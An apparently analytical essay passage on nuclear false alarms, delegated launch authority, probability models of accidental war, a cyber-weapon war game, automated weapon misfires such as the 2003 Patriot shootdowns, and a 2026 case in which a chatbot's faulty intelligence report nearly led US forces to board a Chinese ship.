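Satellite and radar data can expose a false missile warning within minutes, but no comparable test exists for a mistaken belief about an opponent's intentions. In 1981, Andropov called the search for signs of a surprise attack the KGB's main objective. The KGB fed its findings into a computer model known as VRYAN, from the Russian for a sudden nuclear missile attack. The model was supposed to help Soviet leaders judge when the United States might be able to carry out a successful first strike.

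A model like this cannot correct for one-sided evidence. Officers abroad who have orders to look for preparations for war will report troop movements and late-night meetings, but nobody will count how often these happen for other reasons. The reports then seem to confirm the fear that led the KGB to ask for them.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its commanders practiced a nuclear attack on Soviet forces. To an outside observer, rehearsing a nuclear release looks much like preparing for one, so the exercise was bound to produce the signs that Soviet intelligence was looking for. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded.

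American analysts disagreed about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that they saw no genuine danger of imminent war. A later secret report, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The loaded aircraft show that the Soviet military took the exercise seriously, but commanders may take that precaution without expecting a war. It is also unclear whether VRYAN had anything to do with the alert. But if NATO had noticed the bombers and loaded its own in response, Soviet officers would have had real preparations to report.

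### January 25, 1995: the Norwegian rocket

The last of these alarms came on January 25, 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A large research rocket launched from the coast of Norway looked on Russian radars like the first stage of an American nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin reported that the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

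The radar correctly detected a rocket, but people were wrong about what it might be, and a second radar would not necessarily have corrected them. The Russian government does not appear to have published anything like Brown's memos, so it is hard to say how long the alarm lasted, who dismissed it, or whether Yeltsin did more than open a communications link.

### The alarms under three rules

The table applies three rules to the incidents, regardless of which country was involved or whether the rule was in force at the time. Under the first, which no government is known to have adopted, missiles launch as soon as a warning of attack arrives, with no human decision. The second follows the instructions Eisenhower approved in 1959, and the third uses Perimeter's conditions.

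| Alarm | Launch on sensor warning alone | 1959 instructions | Perimeter | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | Launch, if one radar is enough | No retaliation, but possible use against a submarine | No launch | What the satellites showed |
| November 9, 1979 | Launch, if the rule relies on NORAD's display; no launch if it uses the sensors directly | No retaliation, but possible use against a submarine | No launch | How the test data reached the live system |
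| June 3, 1980 | Same as November 9 | No retaliation, but possible use against a submarine | No launch | Why the officers took so long to end the alarm |
| June 6, 1980 | Same as November 9 | No retaliation | No launch | Why the new software missed the error |
| September 26, 1983 | Launch, if the satellite is enough; no launch if radar must agree | No retaliation | No launch | How far up the alarm went |
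| January 25, 1995 | Possible launch, if a single rocket is enough | No retaliation | No launch, though leaders may have begun activation | What Yeltsin ordered |

Able Archer is not in the table because no sensor reported an attack, so none of the rules would have produced a launch. The danger was that people would decide to strike first, and the aircraft in East Germany were probably closer to nuclear use than anything in the American alarms.

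The first column depends largely on where the rule gets its data. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were correct, and the false attack arose in the computers and communications equipment that handled their reports. A machine that launched on NORAD's processed warning would have started a war three times in seven months, while one that took its data straight from the satellites and radars would have done nothing. In 1983 the sensor was wrong, so a direct connection would not have helped, and only a second kind of sensor could have prevented a launch.

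Eisenhower's instructions would have prevented retaliation in each false alarm, because commanders could still reach the president and no nuclear weapon had exploded. Their weak point is again the authority to defend against an attack from the sea. The displays on November 9 and June 3 showed submarine-launched missiles approaching, and a commander who believed the displays could have used a nuclear weapon on any Soviet submarine he had located. None of the records suggests that any commander came close to doing so.

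Perimeter does best, but these alarms were an easy test for it. All were false reports of missiles, which its designers had planned for by requiring both nuclear explosions and lost contact. None involved an accidental explosion or a breakdown in communications, so they cannot show how Perimeter would have handled either. Perimeter's use of physical sensors to detect explosions also matters. On June 3, a faulty 46-cent chip made the Pentagon's display show that 220 missiles had already landed. An automatic system that accepted that display as proof of nuclear explosions would have treated one of its two conditions as met.

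### Good checks or good luck

Hart and Goldwater thought the safeguards had worked. They denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had evaluated the false data correctly and senior leaders controlled the many steps that remained between starting engines and attacking. Brown drew the same lesson from the November alarm. By June he was telling Carter that he had lost more confidence in NORAD's computers and considered the situation very serious, though he still trusted the people.

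The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been more likely to believe them. He also thinks that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking why their system let such small faults spread so far.

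Podvig doubts that having a human in the loop guarantees much. The officers in June 1980 had direct evidence that no attack was under way, yet they kept working through their checklists because a screen showed random numbers. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

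Comparing the warnings with independent sensors exposed two quite different faults on three occasions, with different people on duty, so its success was not luck. The timing was lucky, because nothing in the system determined when the faults would occur, and all three false alarms came on days when hardly anyone expected a Soviet attack. It was also lucky that the chip produced nonsense instead of a believable attack. Luck played a larger part in 1983, when the first person to judge the alarm happened to know the software and distrust it.

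Only alarms that ended well are available for study. If one had led to a nuclear war, there might have been no Senate inquiry and no historians to request the memos. Anyone able to study these alarms will therefore find only successes, whether the danger was slight or considerable. Many harmless alarms are missing too. The Soviet Union apparently had its own false alarm from a training tape in the 1970s, and almost nothing about it is public.

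## 1981–2023: How alerts and delegated authority interact in a crisis

In the 1980s, a small group of American analysts studied what might happen if several things went wrong at once while both superpowers had their forces on alert. This was a harder problem than the usual investigation of a Cold War false alarm, which looked for a single fault, such as one in a chip or a test program.

In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair objected that earlier analysts had concentrated on the strength and survival of missiles and bombers and neglected the system that would have to detect an attack and direct the response. The 1981 study by Hamre and colleagues was an early exception. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* also singles out a 1983 book by the political scientist Paul Bracken and a large 1987 volume that Ashton Carter, later secretary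 of defense, edited with two colleagues.

### Small faults in a tightly coupled system

Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, accepted that a single fault was very unlikely to start a war in peacetime, and thought layers of checks had made this less likely than it had been 25 years earlier. He worried instead about tight coupling, in which a disturbance in one part of a system quickly affects the rest. An army can lose a regiment while its other units carry on. A nuclear force is less able to absorb a loss, because one enemy submarine near the coast might destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Its commanders therefore prepare immediate responses to even small threats, which is why a command aircraft took off from Hawaii in 1980 after a chip failed in Colorado.

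Bracken's best example of several errors at once dates from November 5, 1956. Hungary was in revolt, Britain and France were attacking Egypt, and Moscow had just suggested joint military action with the United States at Suez. That night the American headquarters in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, reportedly feared that these events might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The jets turned out to be swans, and the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president. The bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Each report was easy to explain, but together they seemed to confirm one another. Bracken expected more such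 coincidences as both sides installed more sensors in more places.

He compared nuclear alerts to the mobilizations of 1914, when each army's preparations prompted its neighbors to prepare too. The mobilization plans worked as intended. A New York Review of Books article about his 1983 book pointed out that those plans took two or three days to unfold, whereas nuclear plans might take 20 minutes.

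The superpowers had at least one small exchange of this kind. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. The submarines soon withdrew. This could be read as a successful warning, and Bracken agreed that such measures are manageable in peacetime, when each side can see that most of the other's forces are inactive. In a crisis, Soviet officers might have mistaken the same bomber movements for preparations to attack.

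Scott Sagan asked in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) whether good organization can overcome these problems. According to high reliability theory, people can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train staff well and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in any tightly coupled system so complex that faults combine in unforeseen ways. Nuclear weapons seemed to favor high reliability theory, since everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental war and none had happened. Sagan therefore searched the records for near misses, and asked whether the safeguards had worked as intended and whether the military had learned from its errors.

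He concluded that normal accident theory was the better guide. On October 28, 1962, for example, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view. The Air Force had hurriedly turned this radar toward Cuba as an extra safeguard, and it produced a false warning.

Sagan's evidence shows that safeguards can cause problems of their own. It does less to settle the dispute, because a believer in high reliability can count every dismissed alarm as a success. Perrow's theory also does not specify how often accidents will happen, and an accident every 50 years calls for very different policies from one every 5,000.

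### How fear builds on both sides

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Combined with what Bracken and Blair describe, it could work like this:

1. One side raises its alert to protect its forces. It disperses bombers, sends submarines to sea and moves leaders to shelters.
2. The other side detects this. Most steps that help a force survive an attack also help it to launch one, so observers cannot be sure which they are seeing.
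3. The second side raises its own alert, and the first takes this as confirmation that it was right to worry.
4. Each side now expects less warning, since forces on alert can strike sooner.
5. Leaders who may have only a few minutes worry that they will not be able to give an order in time. They authorize commanders to act without them, or switch on a system such as Perimeter.
6. More people can now start a war. If the other side finds out, it has a new reason to be afraid.

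This sequence can happen without anyone wanting a war or making a technical mistake. Bracken thought both governments could end up believing that war was coming anyway and that their only choice was whether to strike first or second.

Blair (2014) argued in *Mad Fiction* that commanders on both sides had come close to this view before any crisis began. They doubted that pre-delegation, automatic systems or launch on warning would work after an attack on the leadership. Missiles from Soviet submarines might have reached Washington in six minutes, perhaps before anyone had told the president. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair concluded that both sides preferred to attack first, while their leaders and communications were intact.

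Blair knew the launch procedures well, and Butler's testimony supports his account of how strongly they favored a quick launch. The evidence that leaders would have chosen to strike first is weaker. No president or general secretary ever faced that choice, and Podvig disputes that the Soviet side had such a preference.

The fifth step is not inevitable either. During the Cuban crisis, leaders both loosened and tightened control over nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that General Lauris Norstad, the allied commander in Europe, received prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Yet Kennedy tightened the orders for the missiles in Turkey, and Malinovsky did the same for the forces in Cuba. Some of the delegation also dated from earlier years. Blair writes that General Thomas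 Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command, was sure he could send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy, although Kennedy had neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters.

Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that other states may plan to loosen control as a crisis develops if they cannot tolerate their weapons failing. These states would then loosen control when officers were most likely to misread what they saw.

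### When delegation steadies a crisis and when it unsettles one

Feaver and Geers add a third demand to the always/never problem: civilians should control nuclear weapons much more closely than other weapons. Carter, writing in *Scientific American* in 1985, called the original two demands positive and negative control. Sagan thought reconciling them was impossible, and according to a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible".

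Pre-delegation has advantages over the alternatives. Legal succession is slow, and Feaver and Geers doubt that many of the officials in line would know the war plans. If command passed automatically down the military hierarchy instead, several people could each believe they were acting as president, especially if communications kept failing and returning. With pre-delegation, the legal authority stays with the president.

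A commander who is expected to act alone must have everything he needs to issue a valid order. He could therefore issue an unauthorized order, and nobody below him could tell the difference. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground, which Eisenhower's instructions did not allow.

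A rough calculation shows when delegation can deter a first strike. Suppose a government assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 100 to being struck first, and F to striking first, including any retaliation. If the chance that its opponent is about to attack is p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first is better only if p is greater than F/100. If killing the opponent's leaders would prevent most of the retaliation, F might be 40, and the government would strike once it thought an enemy attack was more than 40 percent likely. If the opponent has delegated authority to commanders who can retaliate without their leaders, F might be 90, and the threshold would rise to 90 percent.

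Delegation therefore stabilizes a crisis if the likely attacker would otherwise be tempted to attempt decapitation and knows that it would no longer work. Secret delegation does not have this effect. Delegation also adds little stability when p is 1 or 2 percent, because neither government would strike first anyway.

Delegation increases the number of people who might start a war by mistake. Feaver and Geers say that up to seven American commanders had authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading a crisis badly enough to fire, the chance that at least one would do so is about 7 in 1,000. An opponent who fears such a mistake will also have a higher estimate of p, which undoes some of the benefit of delegation. With machines, copies of the same software are likely to make the same error at the same time, so a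 second copy provides little protection against an error by the first.

Like Eisenhower, Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is much stronger for air-defense weapons than for weapons that would hit the opponent's homeland. They also doubt that a president could easily take back delegated authority in a fast-moving crisis, whatever the instructions say.

### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

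*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies Bayes' rule to warning systems, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. The rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's belief that an attack is under way, given how often the system makes each error and how likely an attack was before the alarm.

Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and produces three serious false alarms in two years, roughly the American record for 1979 and 1980. The chance of a false alarm on any given day is then 3/730, or about 0.41 percent. If a is the chance of an attack that day, the chance that an alarm is real is:

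0.99a / (0.99a + 0.0041(1 − a))

In quiet times a might be 1 in 100,000. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is then about 0.24 percent, so an officer who assumes it is false will almost always be right. In a crisis a might be 1 in 1,000, which raises the probability to about 19 percent. If a reaches 1 in 100, it rises to about 71 percent. The sensors have not changed, but the officers have more reason to expect an attack, perhaps only because the other side has responded to their own side's alert.

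An independent check is valuable here. If a second sensor that would also detect 99 percent of attacks shows nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 19 percent back to about 0.24 percent.

Yet American procedures relied less on such checks in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information that an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two justified a "high-confidence" warning, so a tense political situation could take the place of a second sensor.

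This had some basis, since in the example above the crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 100 and the alarm multiplies them by about 240. But even with both, the probability of an attack is only 19 percent, so a "high-confidence" warning based on them would be wrong about four times in five. A second independent sensor would confirm a false alarm only if it also erred within the same few minutes, whereas a crisis lasts for days or weeks and would seem to confirm every false alarm in that time.

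NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The suspicion was reasonable, but it meant that NORAD could mistake a broken radar for confirmation of a false warning from a faulty satellite.

Alerts probably also produce more false alarms, since more aircraft and ships are moving and more people are looking for threats. If the false-alarm rate were ten times higher, the 19 percent would fall to about 2 percent. Officers should then trust each alarm less, but they would have little idea how much less, because there have been too few crises to measure the rate.

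Having less time also makes it more likely that leaders must decide before staff have resolved an alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time staff need to resolve a routine alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it is still unresolved when leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. If staff need two minutes on average, about 2 percent of alarms remain unresolved after eight minutes and about 37 percent after two.

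### Estimates of accidental war

Even a small yearly risk of a launch on a false warning adds up over decades. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one such launch in 40 years is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 percent. At 1 in 100 a year, it is about 33 percent. These figures assume the same risk every year, although it is probably concentrated in a few bad weeks.

Early estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war focused on crises. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) modeled the American warning system and found accidental war improbable under a policy of launching under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. In these models, launching under attack requires evidence from both satellites and radar, while launch on warning requires only one of them. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's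 data on false alarms, assumed launch on warning, and estimated a chance of about 50 percent that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. That estimate applies only to lengthy crises, which most years do not have, so it is not the yearly chance of war.

Later authors tried to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war from all causes. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. Barrett and colleagues estimated only the risk that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. They ran their model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges of possible values.

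| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly chance | Over 40 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war, any cause | About 1% (0.3% to 3%) | 33% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war, any cause | 0.38% | 14% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch on a false warning at any time | Median 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 30% |
| Barrett and colleagues | The same, if possible only in a crisis | Median 0.3% (0.001% to 5%) | 11% |

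The middle estimates conflict, since they put one kind of accidental nuclear war at 0.9 percent and nuclear war from all causes, which includes it, at 0.38 percent. The ranges are wide enough to be compatible, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values.

The paper's most informative result is that crises account for roughly half the risk in its main model, although they take up only about half a day per year on average. This average comes from assuming that a serious crisis begins about once every 50 years, with an upper limit of three times as often, and lasts 13 to 30 days. In the model, a day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, partly because routine alarms count as serious during a crisis if staff cannot resolve them in time.

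Longer decision times therefore help considerably. The median yearly risk in the main model would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5 percent if both secretly took their forces off alert half the time. New Paradigms Forum's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* likewise suggests focusing on how much time leaders have, because disputes over taking missiles off alert have pitted the risk of accidents against the need to deter an attack.

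All these estimates are weak on the most important question, which is what a leader would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had reached a leader for a possible launch decision, the Norwegian rocket in 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. For events that have never happened, they first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the cases observed. With a single case, this method gives an average launch probability of one in three, which reflects how little anyone knows more than any evidence about presidents.

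The model's alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system behaves similarly. They also treat most of the inputs as unrelated, although Bracken's main concern was that faults and reactions would be related in a crisis. Their model probably overstates some of the risks it includes and misses others.

History can do little to test the results. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an accidental launch is strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about 8 percent. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of 37 years without one would still be 47 percent.

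Hellman concedes that engineering methods fit nuclear deterrence poorly, because crises vary in severity and depend heavily on people, while a cooling pump either works or fails. He still thinks an estimate accurate to within a factor of 10 or 100 is useful, because it can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 a year from one of 1 in 100 million. The published numbers can't support much more precision than that.

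Barrett's later paper for RAND leaves out the numbers and uses fault trees, diagrams that start with a disaster and work back through the events that could cause it. A branch may require all of its conditions to hold or only one. The three trees cover a false alarm, a conventional war near Russia that turns nuclear, and a mistaken launch through Perimeter. In one example of the conventional war turning nuclear, NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to win a conventional battle, and Russian leaders think NATO is trying to take away their option to use nuclear weapons. They respond with a small nuclear strike, which leads to a larger exchange.

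Such diagrams show which steps to block, though not which path is most likely. They also allow for a crisis that only one side has noticed, as some analysts believe happened during Able Archer. The side that hasn't noticed has no reason to be careful. Barrett adds that Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015, so its leaders had less evidence that no attack was coming.

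### War games with a vulnerable command system

Computer networks have given leaders a new reason to doubt their command systems. According to Blair, a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over the main radio station for sending launch orders to Trident missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer immediately carry out an unexpected launch order.

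In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested how people respond to this kind of weakness, using a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers told each team, at random, that it had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown time, that the neighbor had such a weapon against it, that both were true, or that neither was.

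| What the team was told | Went on nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|
| It had the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides had it | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbor had it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side had it | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81 percent of all teams went on nuclear alert and 9 percent used nuclear weapons.

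These results are evidence against a simple version of reciprocal fear. In 1987 Carter and his coeditors warned that superpowers might fear the weakness of their command systems so much that they would consider striking first. In the game, no team with only a vulnerable command system used nuclear weapons. Many players said the weakness made them more cautious, in some cases because they doubted their weapons would work. The teams that used nuclear weapons all had the cyber weapon, and many players were overconfident about it. About 30 percent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included it in their plans for the second crisis.

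However, vulnerable teams tried to delegate authority to lower levels. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and to tell the neighbor so. To deter a cyber attack this way, the team would have had to accept a very loose trigger. Unlike Eisenhower's rule for retaliation or Perimeter, the plan did not require a nuclear explosion, so a commander who mistook a computer failure for sabotage could have started a nuclear war. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

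The evidence on delegation comes mostly from written plans that Schneider and colleagues quote, so it is unclear how common delegation was. The figures for nuclear use also depend on few cases, since 9 percent of 115 teams is about ten. 16 percent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. Most importantly for the theory, no opponent responded to the teams' moves. The researchers could therefore observe people loosening control when they felt vulnerable, but not whether a rival would have noticed and done the same.

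Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command networks over more centers and connections, so that an attacker would be less confident of disabling them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* agrees that highly centralized networks can encourage deliberate escalation, but warns that complexity makes inadvertent escalation more likely. Extra connections would therefore have to be simple enough for operators to understand what had failed.

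## 2003–2026: Automated weapons and AI reports outside the nuclear chain

Armed forces have let machines fire conventional weapons without a person's approval for decades, mostly to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The Killian panel gave the same reason in 1955 for letting officers fire nuclear air-defense weapons. Once a sailor switches a ship's Phalanx gun to automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself.

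The table separates well-documented authority from claims with less evidence behind them.

| System | What happens without a fresh approval | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship's gun | It fires at incoming missiles and aircraft | Range of about a mile; the crew can switch it off | Well documented |
| Patriot air defense, automatic mode | It fires at what its software classifies as a missile | The crew chooses the mode and can intervene | Well documented |
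| Harpy, an Israeli attack drone | It dives on enemy radars it detects | The operator chooses the area; fuel limits the time | Well documented |
| Kargu-2 drone in Libya, 2020 | It may have attacked without a link to its operator | Unknown | UN experts described the capability but did not show that it was used |
| American cyber operations | Officials below the president approve some of them | Conditions are secret | A 2018 directive exists; its text is classified |
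| "MonsterMind" cyber defense | It would strike back at the source of an attack | Unknown | Edward Snowden's claim, which the government has not confirmed |

The cyber directive resembles Eisenhower's instructions more than Phalanx because it gives authority to human officials. It lets the secretary of defense approve certain urgent operations that would otherwise go to the president. It is not publicly known whether any of those officials have in turn let software attack a foreign network.

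Drones are harder to classify. In Ukraine, software steers some of them through the last stretch of an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, but a person has usually picked the target by then. With Harpy, a person picks only an area, and the drone attacks whichever radar it finds there. Of the well-documented systems in the table, Harpy comes closest to holding escalation authority in an attack, since the radar might belong to a country that nobody meant to fight.

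### A new command and a faster missile shield

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to bring military drone operations together. The Pentagon wants to open the command by October 2027 and needs Congress to agree (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A four-star officer would lead it, and each armed service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

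Hegseth tasked the command with "scaling" autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. This work consists of buying, organizing and training, and does not by itself permit any machine to fire. But it would field many more weapons whose operating mode someone has to set correctly.

Plans for missile defense limit the time for human approval more directly. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. These would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, which for an intercontinental missile lasts roughly three to five minutes. Satellites would need part of that time to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor would need most of the rest to reach it. The conference in November 1979 took almost six minutes, and one that long would end too late to fire an interceptor.

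Trump's order did not specify who would approve a launch, and an officer with advance authority, rather than a computer, could fire the interceptor within seconds. But the officer would have time to do little except accept the software's classification. Firing an interceptor by mistake would do much less harm than firing a retaliatory missile by mistake, because the interceptor would destroy a rocket and not a city. If the rocket were a Russian satellite launcher, though, the United States would have attacked Russia in peacetime.

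### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23, 2003. A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both men in the Tornado.

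People launched this missile, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement. It placed much of the blame on the classification. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to what Iraq might have. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify the aircraft.

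Two further checks had failed before the crew saw anything. The Tornado's equipment for answering the query had probably broken down. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring unit and lacked fuller information about nearby aircraft. Like the officers of submarine B-59, they had to judge an apparent attack while partly cut off from the people who could have explained it.

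Soon afterward, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

On April 2 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None*, by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, an officer at a higher headquarters saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The officer meant this as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

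A rule requiring human approval would not have addressed the first case, because a person did approve the machine's mistake. It would have addressed only the second, in which a person unknowingly removed the last obstacle to such a mistake.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported that its operation had been largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a war with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With 60 batteries deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times. At an error rate of one in a million, that would produce two or three dangerous mistakes, about as many as occurred. Most peacetime nuclear warnings were also false because real attacks were rare. NORAD's officers knew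 this, but the Patriot crews had trained as if attacks were common.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which helps only if they understand the situation better than the machine does. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, under its captain's direction, fired two missiles at two American fighters in the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit its target, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second fighter, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The ship had been treating a friendly aircraft as an incoming cruise missile, and the first clear outside warning came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group who noticed friendly markings on the track. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators concluded the captain had "low situational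 awareness" and that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

### The Chinese ship

The Patriot crews were looking at a radar track, but in the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a written report that contained a chatbot's error.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN revealed the incident, which took place during the war between the United States and Iran, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published on September 18. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters for American commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese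 Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

U.S. commanders believed a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo on a Chinese ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

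It is less clear who checked and why. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That is probably a misreading, because in the other accounts that analyst made the mistake. The safeguards worked, though late, only if someone checked because a rule required it before any boarding, and not because they happened to be suspicious.

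The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, and apparently only two of them described the boarding party. One called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond. So no official has publicly confirmed or denied the account. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

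The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's opinion, and a 1993 precedent counts against it. American officials insisted that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. However, China had consented to that inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded during a war, and a Chinese crew or escort might have resisted. Boarding would probably have caused a serious diplomatic crisis. War seems possible but much less likely.

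The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who led the war game on cyber weapons, says in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain or even question where their data came from. AI, she adds, makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

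### How people treat a machine's advice

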